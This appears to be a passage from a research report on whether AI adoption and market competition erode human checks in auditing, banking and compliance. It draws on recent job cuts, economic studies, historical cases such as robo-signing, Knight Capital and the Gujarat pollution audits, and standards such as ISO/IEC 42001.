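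Burnet does not believe AI will ever run an audit, because reaching a conclusion takes human judgement. Her firm sells that judgement, which gives her a reason to hold this view. A firmer reason to expect people to stay involved is that the regulator holds auditors accountable for explaining and verifying what their machines produce. This should keep a person's name on every audit opinion, but it does not determine how much of the underlying work that person will have read.

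### Cuts to audit staff

The large accounting firms have usually spared their audit divisions when they cut jobs, because demand for audits is fairly stable, but that has begun to change. PwC cut 175 junior auditors in 2025, according to Scottish Financial News' *KPMG to cut 600 UK jobs*. In October that year KPMG cut 195 people, just over 2% of its American audit staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Cuts 195 US Audit Staff in Fourth Layoff in Three Years* (2025).

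In March 2026 KPMG's British firm confirmed that it planned to cut audit jobs but did not say how many. Business Recorder (2026) put the number at up to 440, about 6% of the division's 7,100 staff. Most of those at risk were assistant managers, who are qualified accountants.

KPMG UK attributed the cut to too few people leaving voluntarily, which could account for all of it. If a firm recruits on the assumption that 15% of its auditors will leave each year and only 9% do, it has 6% too many, even if AI has changed nothing. *KPMG to shave more than 500 roles from UK headcount* (2026) also casts doubt on the popular reading that the redundancies show AI taking over junior work. But KPMG's explanation is incomplete. A firm that expected to need more auditors soon would have less reason to pay surplus auditors to leave, and AI may have reduced the number KPMG expects to need.

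In the United States, KPMG has linked its cuts to technology more directly. It attributed its October 2025 cuts partly to changes in how it conducts audits. In April 2026 it announced that it would cut 10% of its American audit partners. According to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026), the firm wanted to match the size and skills of its teams to "the power of our audit platform".

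The loss of partners may matter more for oversight than the larger number of junior job cuts, because a partner takes final responsibility for each audit. If the remaining 90% of partners took over all the work, each would have 11% more, and the final human check would be less thorough unless better tools made up the difference. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Cuts 400 Consulting Jobs, Phases Out Federal Auditing* (2026) reports that KPMG is also giving up its audits of federal agencies, so the increase in each partner's work may be smaller.

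KPMG's reasons for the cuts were staff turnover, technology and the needs of the market. These do not establish that competition caused any of the cuts. "The needs of the market" could refer to pressure from rivals' prices, but also to many other things.

### Did earlier AI replace auditors?

Two studies of earlier AI reached opposite conclusions about audit jobs. Fedyk and colleagues (2022) found that jobs grew more slowly at American audit firms that used AI, and concluded that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors". Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, object that slower growth is still growth. They found in their own analysis that offices that adopted AI ended up with more auditors.

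Both studies treated the hiring of AI specialists as a sign that auditors were using AI, and identified the specialists by searching job titles and descriptions for AI keywords. Law and Shen applied this method to more than 407,000 résumés from 648 American audit offices between 2011 and 2019. The number of auditor jobs in offices that hired a specialist grew by 4.3% relative to offices that had not, mainly at junior and middle levels.

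Law and Shen studied individual offices, which let them control for lasting differences between, say, a firm's New York and Cleveland branches. They also reran the earlier analysis and found that its result was robust only when it accounted for both a firm's size and its membership of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The biggest firms are mostly the Big Four, so the two factors are hard to separate, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

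Their own comparison between offices cannot distinguish an increase in total jobs from a shift of jobs between competitors. Suppose two offices employ 100 auditors each. One adopts AI, takes clients from the other and grows to 102 auditors, while the other shrinks to 98. The adopter now has about 4% more auditors than its rival, but the total is still 200. Adopting AI may therefore help an office grow while reducing staff at its competitors, in which case both studies would be partly right.

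An office might also hire AI specialists because it is growing. Law and Shen tried to rule out this explanation by using the local supply of AI specialists to predict which offices would adopt AI, and the result held.

Law and Shen also found that audits improved. Offices with AI specialists judged more accurately whether clients were likely to stay in business and whether their financial controls worked, and their clients were less likely to have to make serious corrections to published accounts. Eleven audit partners told Law and Shen that AI had not lowered fees, because the technology was expensive, audit standards still required the work and pay had risen. AI therefore mostly assisted auditors in that decade, and competition among firms does not seem to have eliminated the benefit.

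The finding may not hold today. The tools used in 2011–2019 flagged unusual entries for people to investigate, while KPMG's agents also do the investigating and draft the conclusions. The same method would also miss much of current adoption, because a local office can now use AI from headquarters or a supplier without hiring a specialist.

### Hiring freezes and job cuts at banks

Law and Shen quote an accountant from an earlier study who expected firms to respond to AI by hiring more slowly instead of dismissing people. Banks now appear to be doing this. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reports that they are freezing recruitment in some areas as they deploy more AI. Bank of America wants to keep its total headcount level while AI makes it more efficient, according to Dong Jing (董静), in *全球大行正“达成共识”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg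 reporting. The bank is still recruiting, and expected 2,000 new full-time employees that June.

A hiring freeze can weaken a human check without any announcement. If alerts grow by 8% a year and the number of investigators stays the same, each investigator will have 26% more alerts to review after three years. Whether the check gets weaker depends on how much of the investigators' work the AI does.

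Zhao Ying (赵颖) reports in *替代低价值人力资本* (2026) that compliance and transaction monitoring are among the areas where banks use AI most, along with customer support and wealth management. David Parsons, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg that the middle office was vulnerable. The middle office sits between the staff who deal with customers and those who process transactions, and it contains much of a bank's risk control. But heavy use of AI in compliance could mean that investigators have better tools, that there are no investigators left, or anything in between, and the largest recent announcement concerns other jobs.

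In October 2026 Barclays announced that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, as it expanded its use of AI. It had already cut 1,000 of them. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, reports that 60% of the cuts would come from support functions. Executives described these cuts as "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", which suggests they would mainly affect software developers rather than compliance staff. Developers commonly check one another's code, so a bank with fewer of them may have fewer people to review each change, especially if AI lets the rest write more.

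Banks' processing departments, known as operations, do many of the routine quality checks closest to the work. In May 2025, Marianne Lake, then head of JPMorgan's consumer bank, described these departments as "at the tip of the spear" in using AI (Toulon, 2026, *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient*). If AI matches payments to invoices, the clerk who used to match them no longer has a chance to notice that an invoice looks odd. The clerk's job was not an oversight role, so a bank could lose this informal check without intending to.

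Some banks use AI to monitor work that people still do. Dong reports that Barclays monitors calls between its human agents and customers with AI, aiming to raise efficiency rather than cut jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, generative AI summarised more than 8 million of these calls. A manager could never have listened to that many, so AI may have extended supervision in this case.

Banks are also recruiting fewer of the people who might become senior checkers. Debasish Patnaik of QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, told Bloomberg that large banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds. That figure doesn't cover compliance trainees. Patnaik doubts that banks will stop recruiting junior analysts altogether, because they can't hire people with senior judgement from outside.

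The banks' stated reasons deserve some suspicion. Zhao reports that some observers think banks attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI. Chief executives have good reason to do so, since investors may see cuts as a sign of trouble unless they are attributed to AI, in which case they may look like progress. Cameron cites a figure that 21% of American job-cut announcements in 2026 up to September mentioned AI, which may overstate AI's role for the same reason.

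The evidence that companies feel competitive pressure to adopt AI is stronger than the evidence that this pressure has led them to drop human checks. *Audit partners concerned about AI risks* (Cohn, 2026) reports a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, in which audit partners ranked competitive pressure related to AI among the top risks facing companies. But a company could respond to that pressure by automating its sales department and leaving its compliance department unchanged.

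### What large companies disclose

Companies publish little about any of this. In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, reported on how 200 large companies write about the risks of AI. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including annual reports and policies, for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue. An AI model classified the passages, and people reviewed its classifications.

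Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. None of the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk, and an estimated 0.9% of the top 1,000 did. The 0.9% estimate is based on one company in the random sample, weighted to represent nine.

Almost none of the top 100 companies acknowledged competition as a risk, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the catalogue's definition leaves out competition among firms that adopt AI. Two other categories are closer to the loss of human checks. Six companies acknowledged that people might rely on AI too much or use it unsafely, and four acknowledged the loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI. These numbers are also low, given that nearly all 100 companies deploy AI.

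A company that says nothing about AI risks may still be managing them. It may prefer not to show competitors how it works, or fear that admitting a risk will attract criticism. In the study, 71 of the top 100 companies described some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three were acting on risks they had not named. The search could also have missed documents. Saeri and colleagues invited 173 companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied.

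A company can write at length about responsible AI without changing what it does, as some have done with environmental reports. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. If the same is true of AI, published reports will be least informative about harm to the public.

### Data that would isolate competition

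To find out whether competition weakens human checks, a researcher would need to know how much checking firms do per transaction, before and after they adopt AI, in markets with few rivals and with many. The figures below are invented and show hours of human review per 1,000 alerts.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with few rivals | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Markets with many rivals | 50 | 30 | −20 |

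Firms in both kinds of market cut at least ten hours, which they would presumably have done for the savings alone. Competition would account for the extra ten hours cut in the crowded markets if the markets were alike in every other way that mattered, but they usually aren't. Markets with few rivals tend to have larger firms, which can afford better AI and may attract stricter supervision.

Audit is a better place to run this test than banking, because a large bank often reviews alerts from many local markets in one centre and cannot easily adjust its staffing to how many banks compete in each town. Law and Shen's interviews suggest that audit firms buy AI nationally but let local offices decide how to use it, so a researcher could compare offices of the same firm, with the same tools, in cities where clients have many or few other auditors to choose from. A merger between two rival audit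 firms would be especially useful, because it reduces competition in some cities and not in others without changing the technology available to the remaining firms.

Competition for a single client can also increase suddenly when the company invites bids for its audit, because its current auditor has to compete for work it might otherwise have kept. If auditors that use AI cut their planned hours more sharply in these contests than auditors that don't, competition is probably affecting how they use the savings from AI. The KPMG International case resembles this test, but the public record contains only the fee, not the hours.

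Software companies and online platforms could provide faster answers, because many of their errors come to light quickly. A faulty software update may fail within hours. If a company stopped requiring a person to approve each code change, suffered more failures and then restored the requirement, the dates of the two decisions and the cost of the failures between them would show roughly what the check was worth to that company. The reversal would also show that a firm can restore a check after dropping it. A platform that automates the review of harmful posts could keep sending a random sample to people and count how often they disagree with the automated decisions.

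The researcher would need to measure missed errors, such as later corrections to audited accounts, as well as hours of review, because a firm may cut checking that achieved nothing. If crowded markets lost more review hours but had no more corrections than other markets, competition would have removed only waste. If they did have more corrections, the next step would be to find out who bore the losses.

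Regulators are best placed to collect these figures, and publishing them might change what firms do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to publish them. Requiring banks to report how many alerts they close without human review might have a similar effect, though a bank could comply by having someone approve every closure without reading the alert.

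## What happened when earlier technology or competition weakened checks

For some older checks, such as vehicle emissions tests and credit ratings, there are figures that compare markets with many competitors and markets with few. In other cases, firms sped up or automated work that people used to check. Most of these cases went badly, but airlines removed a crew member from the cockpit without any obvious harm to passengers.

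### Foreclosure documents that nobody read

When an American homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the company that collects the payments, called a servicer, can try to take the house. In many states it has to go to court, where it relies on an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee vouches for facts such as how much the borrower owes. The employee is supposed to check the records before signing, and a notary is supposed to witness the signature. In principle this is a human check, because the case cannot go ahead until a person has confirmed the facts.

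The financial crisis of 2008–09 led to a record number of foreclosures, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Board's Actions to Analyze Mortgage Foreclosure Processing Risks* (2012). In autumn 2010 it emerged that employees of mortgage servicers had been signing affidavits in bulk without reading the files. Three banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, then examined the large servicers and published the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). Most servicers' signing procedures did not ensure proper attestation, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2011). The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, also blamed inadequate staffing and training, and weak supervision of outside lawyers.

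In this practice, known as "robo-signing", servicers still had employees sign the files but didn't give them enough time to check them. An employee who gets 20 files in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, while one who gets 200 has 2.4 minutes. In July 2011 the Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that servicers had put timeliness ahead of quality. The servicers' internal audits did not make up for the rushed checks, since the Federal Reserve also reported that those audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

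Competition for customers is an unlikely cause, since borrowers don't choose their servicer. A sudden surge in work and the wages servicers saved by signing quickly would explain most of what happened, though servicers may also have felt pressure from the lenders and investors who hired them.

The harm fell on borrowers and on courts that relied on false statements. American Banker's *The Money Pit* reports that 14 servicers began writing to 4 million people who had lost their homes in 2009 and 2010, to find out whom their practices had harmed. The number harmed was probably much smaller than 4 million, because a borrower may still have owed the money even if nobody had read the affidavit in the case.

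The servicers did not repair the check on their own. In April 2011 they consented to federal orders, generally without accepting the regulators' findings. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later rules require servicers to keep their records so that they can assemble a borrower's file within five days, and under guidance from April 2013, large and midsize banks should review each foreclosure before completing it. These measures supply some of what the signers had lacked, namely the records and a review while the borrower could still keep the house.

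### Knight Capital and the missing stop

Share orders used to pass through people who could question an absurd one. Computers now send orders too quickly for anyone to approve each one, so firms need another way to stop the absurd ones.

On 1 August 2012, certain orders triggered a known defect in the software that Knight Capital, an American broker, used to send orders to exchanges. As CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains, the software could no longer recognise when it had filled an order. It sent millions of erroneous orders. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) notes the charge that the firm had ignored error messages. Knight went on trading while its technology staff looked for the fault. Its risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so it could not halt orders when the firm passed its own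 limits. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* puts the loss at $460 million.

This disaster disrupted the market, but Knight bore much of the damage itself. Self-interest should lead a firm in that position to keep its check, but only if it knows how likely an error is. A firm that thinks it has a one in 10,000 chance each year of losing $460 million will spend no more than $46,000 a year to prevent the loss. If the true chance is one in 100, it should be willing to spend up to $4.6 million a year. A firm can therefore neglect a check even when it would bear all the harm itself, because it has never seen the check fail.

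The remedy was automatic controls rather than a return to human checks. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls that address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit and capital limits, according to Mondaq. For a trading firm, an automatic limit is a better check than human approval because it can act in the milliseconds before an order leaves the firm, which is too fast for a person.

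The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in 2010, and it took effect in 2011, a year before Knight's loss. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The threat of that fine can hardly have mattered beside the loss itself. An inspection before August 2012 that tested whether Knight's controls could stop an order might have helped.

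Competition may have contributed. The orders that set off the fault were eligible for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and a broker that joins such a programme late may lose business. But the commission's case was about inadequate safeguards and doesn't establish that Knight had rushed.

### Airliners without flight engineers

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and operated and monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an account by the American pilots' union ALPA, says the union wanted a third person on the Boeing 737 as extra eyes, ears and hands in case a pilot fell ill or the workload rose. The union also had an interest in protecting jobs.

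By the late 1970s, electronics could do much of the flight engineer's monitoring. Boeing had designed its 767 for a crew of three, but both Boeing and its customers strongly preferred two, according to Hamilton (2026). With a crew of two, airlines would save on wages, and pilots could use one qualification for both the 767 and the smaller 757. A bank has the same motive for automating its alert review.

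An airline could not drop the third crew member on its own, because the aviation regulator had to approve a two-person cockpit. The union opposed the change, and the government set up an inquiry under a deal that averted a walkout in March 1981. Members of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) questioned pilots, engineers and union officials, held public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights. They concluded that two people could safely fly the new DC-9-80, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that year.

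Airline flying has become much safer since then, while two-person crews have become standard. This doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer was harmless, because engines, warning systems and training all improved over the same decades, and a third crew member might have prevented a few of the accidents that still happened. But if engineers had been catching many errors that the instruments and the two pilots missed, removing them should have had a visible effect on the accident record.

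This automation was safer than the signing of foreclosure documents for several reasons. In a crash, an airline loses an aircraft and much of its reputation, and the pilots may die, so the people who make the decisions and fly the planes bear a large share of the harm. Crashes are public, and investigators look for the cause. The task force also heard from opponents of the change before it gave its opinion, whereas no one outside the servicers had examined how fast an employee could safely sign.

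The law also limited how far airlines could cut cockpit crews. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, international rules require at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft, though this may change. An airline therefore cannot undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot, and its rivals need not fear that it will.

### Emissions tests and the customer who wants to pass

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The driver chooses the garage and pays for the test, and most garages also sell repairs. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage cannot compete on price, but it can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

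In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by just under 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, a garage passed a little over one in 100 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

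Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways that affect pass rates, so more detailed comparisons are useful. Some garages serve only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around, did not rise either. New garages, which badly need customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

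The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by wiping the stored faults just beforehand. Wiping them also resets a set of indicators, which stay blank until somebody has driven the car for a while. A car from 1996–2000 can pass with two blank indicators, but a newer one can pass with only one, which makes cheating harder. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had practically no effect for the newer ones. Newer cars also have fewer faults to hide, but the pattern is what one would expect if competition raised pass rates by encouraging cheating.

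Competition between neighbours explains only a small part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass 20–50% of the cars that should fail. Their main estimate is that a garage with five close rivals would pass only about 6% more of these cars than a garage with none. The true effect of competition is probably larger, since a garage with no rival within two blocks may have one a mile away. But even a garage with few rivals in its area would have some reason to please its customers, because they choose it and pay it.

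The result may not apply to every crowded market. In a later theoretical paper, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms need not be vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if misconduct provokes an emotional response. Neither would help much with emissions tests, because a test with a fixed price and two possible results leaves little room to specialise, and few mechanics are likely to be upset about passing a car that should fail.

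Other people breathed the pollution, so neither the driver nor the garage had much reason to object. Enforcement was left to the state, which carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended the licences of 175 garages that year, equal to about 1.5% of the number in the study. The stricter limit for newer cars may have been more effective, because it made the favour harder to grant.

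### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is a check on a borrower's promises, because it estimates for investors how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Rules limit many pension funds and insurers to bonds with certain ratings. The company pays the agency that rates it, and it wants a high rating.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for most of the industry's history. Then Fitch expanded, from fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

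Where Fitch gained market share, its rivals issued higher ratings. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for their finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence weakened.

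The higher ratings were also worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. Otherwise, they would have done little harm. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a high ("investment-grade") one. When its share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

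Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that honesty is an investment for a rating agency. An agency that gives an unwelcome rating annoys a client now but earns trust that will bring it business later. If a new competitor is going to take part of that later business, the agency has less to gain from honesty. The reward is also slow, since a bond may run for ten or twenty years before anyone knows whether its rating was right. If they are right, competition weakens the concern for reputation that people usually hope will protect a check in a competitive market.

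The main challenge came from *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), which found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some way that also affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, for example by predicting Fitch's later growth from its share in 1995, but Bae and colleagues used a different method. Their finding undermines the claim that competition inflated ratings. It bears less directly on how well ratings predicted defaults, though the same hidden differences could have distorted that result too.

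Research on government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers 2000–2016 and finds that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. It also finds that closer regulation weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Together, these studies make it plausible that competition harmed ratings, but they are much weaker evidence than the 28 million emissions tests.

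In other markets, competition seems to have improved the checkers' work. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which competition made share analysts better at their jobs. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether they were right. The arrival of a second rating agency also seems to have improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings. So the number of competitors may matter less than who their customers are and how quickly those customers discover mistakes.

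### The Gujarat trial

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to change who the customer was for pollution audits. Since 1996, industrial plants there that might pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

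A plant could buy a report for as little as $200–300, less than the cost of visiting the plant and taking the measurements. This pressure on fees was much cruder than the argument between KPMG International and its auditor, and many auditors evidently responded by not measuring everything. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the plants broke the legal limit for particles in the air, while ordinary audits reported only 7% over the limit.

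Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
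- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat about a fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the engineers' results.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not from the auditors' character or skill.

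The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in the waste water of the dirtiest plants. That estimate depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when those readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so the plants that cleaned up were those facing the most severe punishment if their pollution was reported honestly.

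Because every plant in the new system got all four parts, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The repeat visits may have mattered too. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants, and each plant has a one in five chance of a repeat visit that would expose the false report, the chance of getting away with all ten is about 11%.

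In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that prevents officials and plants from choosing who audits whom. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes these changes, but J-PAL is the researchers' own organisation, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the reform has worked. India's national government followed in August 2025 with audit rules that also provide for random assignment. According to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025), the rules supplement government inspections rather than replace them. They left the fees and the method of assignment to later guidelines, although the trial suggests these details matter most.

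### More checkers, or a different paymaster

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment by the same four economists, in which an Indian environmental regulator doubled how often government inspectors visited some plants. Compliance rose only slightly.

Adding inspectors might have achieved a good deal, as changing who pays did, if the extra visits had gone to the right places. The researchers had required the regulator to choose the plants for those visits at random. When the regulator made its own choices, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The economists' model implies that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

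The Gujarat trial also added checkers, since somebody had to repeat the auditors' measurements. The trial suggests that a few people who check the checkers can be more useful than many checkers who depend on the firm. In the foreclosure cases, there were already plenty of signatures, and a second signer with the same employer and the same pile of files would have added little.

| Case | Who chose the checker | What weakened or removed the check | Who acted |
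|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure documents | The servicer | Too many files and too little time | Federal regulators |
| Knight Capital | The firm | Automatic trading without a working stop | The SEC, under an existing rule |
| Flight engineers | The airline, within safety rules | Automation, after a public inquiry | Governments kept a minimum of two pilots |
| Emissions tests | The driver | Competition for customers | The state, through audits and stricter tests |
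| Credit ratings | The company rated | Possibly competition for clients | Regulators, to some extent |
| Pollution audits | The plant | Dependence on the client, and low fees | The state, which took over the assignment |

Technology alone did not cause harm in any of the six cases. Automation replaced the flight engineer safely, but Knight Capital was ruined because it had automated its orders without automating the means to stop them. The best evidence that competition weakens checks comes from emissions tests, where car owners could choose a more lenient tester. Most customers of a bank that reviews its own alerts do not want it to overlook money launderers, so the bank is tempted to weaken its checks mainly to save money. Competition might increase that temptation, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

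Public authorities led the remedy in every case where the check had failed. Knight had an obvious reason to improve its controls after losing $460 million, but the servicers, garages and plants had little reason to improve theirs, because others had borne most of the harm. This fits the theory that firms neglect checks when others bear the harm. These cases do not show whether firms could have organised a remedy among themselves, as companies in chemicals and nuclear power have tried to do.

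### How far the cases carry over to AI

These cases are well known because something went wrong or because economists found good data, so they are a poor guide to how often cutting a check does harm. When a firm drops a useless check, there is no hearing to record it. The removal of flight engineers is the only successful one among these cases, but there may have been thousands. The cases may also understate how often firms repair their own checks, because a company that notices a rise in errors and quietly brings back its inspectors will not appear in a regulator's report.

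AI can also do the checking, which the earlier technology mostly could not. A servicer today could use AI to compare every affidavit with the loan file, and it would probably catch more errors than an employee with two minutes for each. Regulators could use the same tools. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat only a fifth of the auditors' measurements because each one required a visit. But where the evidence is already digital, a supervisor could recheck all of it at little expense.

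The foreclosure case therefore gives good reason not to ask people to approve more than they can read, but little reason to keep people where a machine can read everything. The cases about paid checkers are more relevant to AI, because they depend on what the checker gains by being lenient and not on how much it can read. Software earns no fees, but its supplier does and could lose them by being strict. If banks bought alert review from outside suppliers and could switch to whichever closed the most alerts, the suppliers would have much the same incentive to set a lenient threshold as a garage has when it inspects an old car.

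## What standards bodies and professional regulators require

A standard can discourage a firm from dropping a check even if the body that wrote it cannot punish anyone. Courts, insurers and customers need some idea of what a careful firm does, and a published standard gives them one. Suppose dropping a check saves a bank 100 a year, and the extra errors lead to claims averaging 200 a year. If courts find the bank careless in 20% of those claims, it expects to pay 40 and drops the check. If a recognised standard includes the check, claimants can point out that it is missing. If they then win 80% of the time, the bank expects to pay 160 and keeps the check. As in the assurance game, the effect is probably strongest while most firms follow the standard, because a court may doubt that a step everyone skips is part of ordinary care.

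This works only if the standard requires something specific enough that a claimant can show it is missing. If it requires "appropriate" review, the bank can produce a policy explaining why a lighter review was appropriate. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects negligence claims over AI in auditing to depend on whether the auditor used the AI appropriately, not on the AI product, though no court has tested this. It therefore matters a great deal whether a standard requires a person to approve a particular step, requires a documented process, or only requires someone to be accountable for the result.

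### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. To comply with it, a bank that let AI close money-laundering alerts would have to assess the risks, including those to people outside the bank. It would also have to assign responsibilities, keep records, audit its own arrangements and have top management review them. The bank must justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. The accompanying guidance suggests human reviewers with the authority to override the AI, but only as one option. A bank could close alerts without an investigator and still comply, as long as it had assessed and documented the decision.

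The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It recommends that organisations define who oversees their AI, document and assess how that oversight works, and have a way to switch off a system that does not work as intended. Assessing oversight is valuable because a bank that did it seriously would test whether its investigators catch errors. But the bank still decides how much oversight it needs, and could decide that low-risk alerts need none.

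Both texts must apply to hospitals and toy makers as well as banks, so they can hardly list the steps that need a person. Standards for a single profession can be more specific.

### Where audit standards already require a person

International audit standards require the partner in charge of an audit to review the work on significant judgements. For a listed company, the partner cannot date the audit report until a second reviewer from outside the team has finished. American rules also forbid an audit firm to release its report before a second reviewer approves. The audit cannot finish without these steps, so they come close to being human checkpoints, but nothing guarantees that the reviewers have enough time.

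Both steps come near the end of the audit. When the standard-setters wrote these rules, they could assume that junior auditors had read the underlying evidence. Now an AI agent could read the contracts, draft the conclusion and write the summary, and both reviewers could still do everything the rules explicitly require of them at the final stage. The international quality management standard, ISQM 1, requires each firm to identify risks to its audits and respond to them, but the firm designs the response.

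The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes these standards, has started to address AI. In August 2026 it proposed changes to three of its standards (Cohn, 2026, *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*). In November it published the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*. The guides add no requirements, and the board does not expect to publish the one on overseeing AI within an individual audit until April or May 2027.

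The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, has taken a general position on AI. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks that AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026). In November 2025, before he took over, board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear principles for using AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* reports that clear guidance on AI was also a theme of the 71 letters the board received when it asked for views on its priorities in 2026.

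The board's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to Hagy (2026) in *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*. The version that the board adopted in 2024 requires each firm to name people who are responsible for its quality controls. This helps establish who is responsible if a firm uses AI badly, but not how much of the AI's work a person should check. The main American professional body for accountants also warns in its guidance that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

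Internal auditors follow the Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025. The head of internal audit must ensure that someone supervises each piece of work, and must approve the final report or delegate approval to another auditor. An outside assessor reviews the whole department at least every five years. As with external audit, a person must approve the conclusion, but AI could have examined most of the evidence.

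| Standard | Person required at a given step | Documented process | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None for individual decisions | Required | People whom top management appoints |
| NIST framework | None | Recommended | Senior leaders, as a recommendation |
| International audit standards | Partner, and a second reviewer for listed companies | Required | The partner and the firm's leaders |
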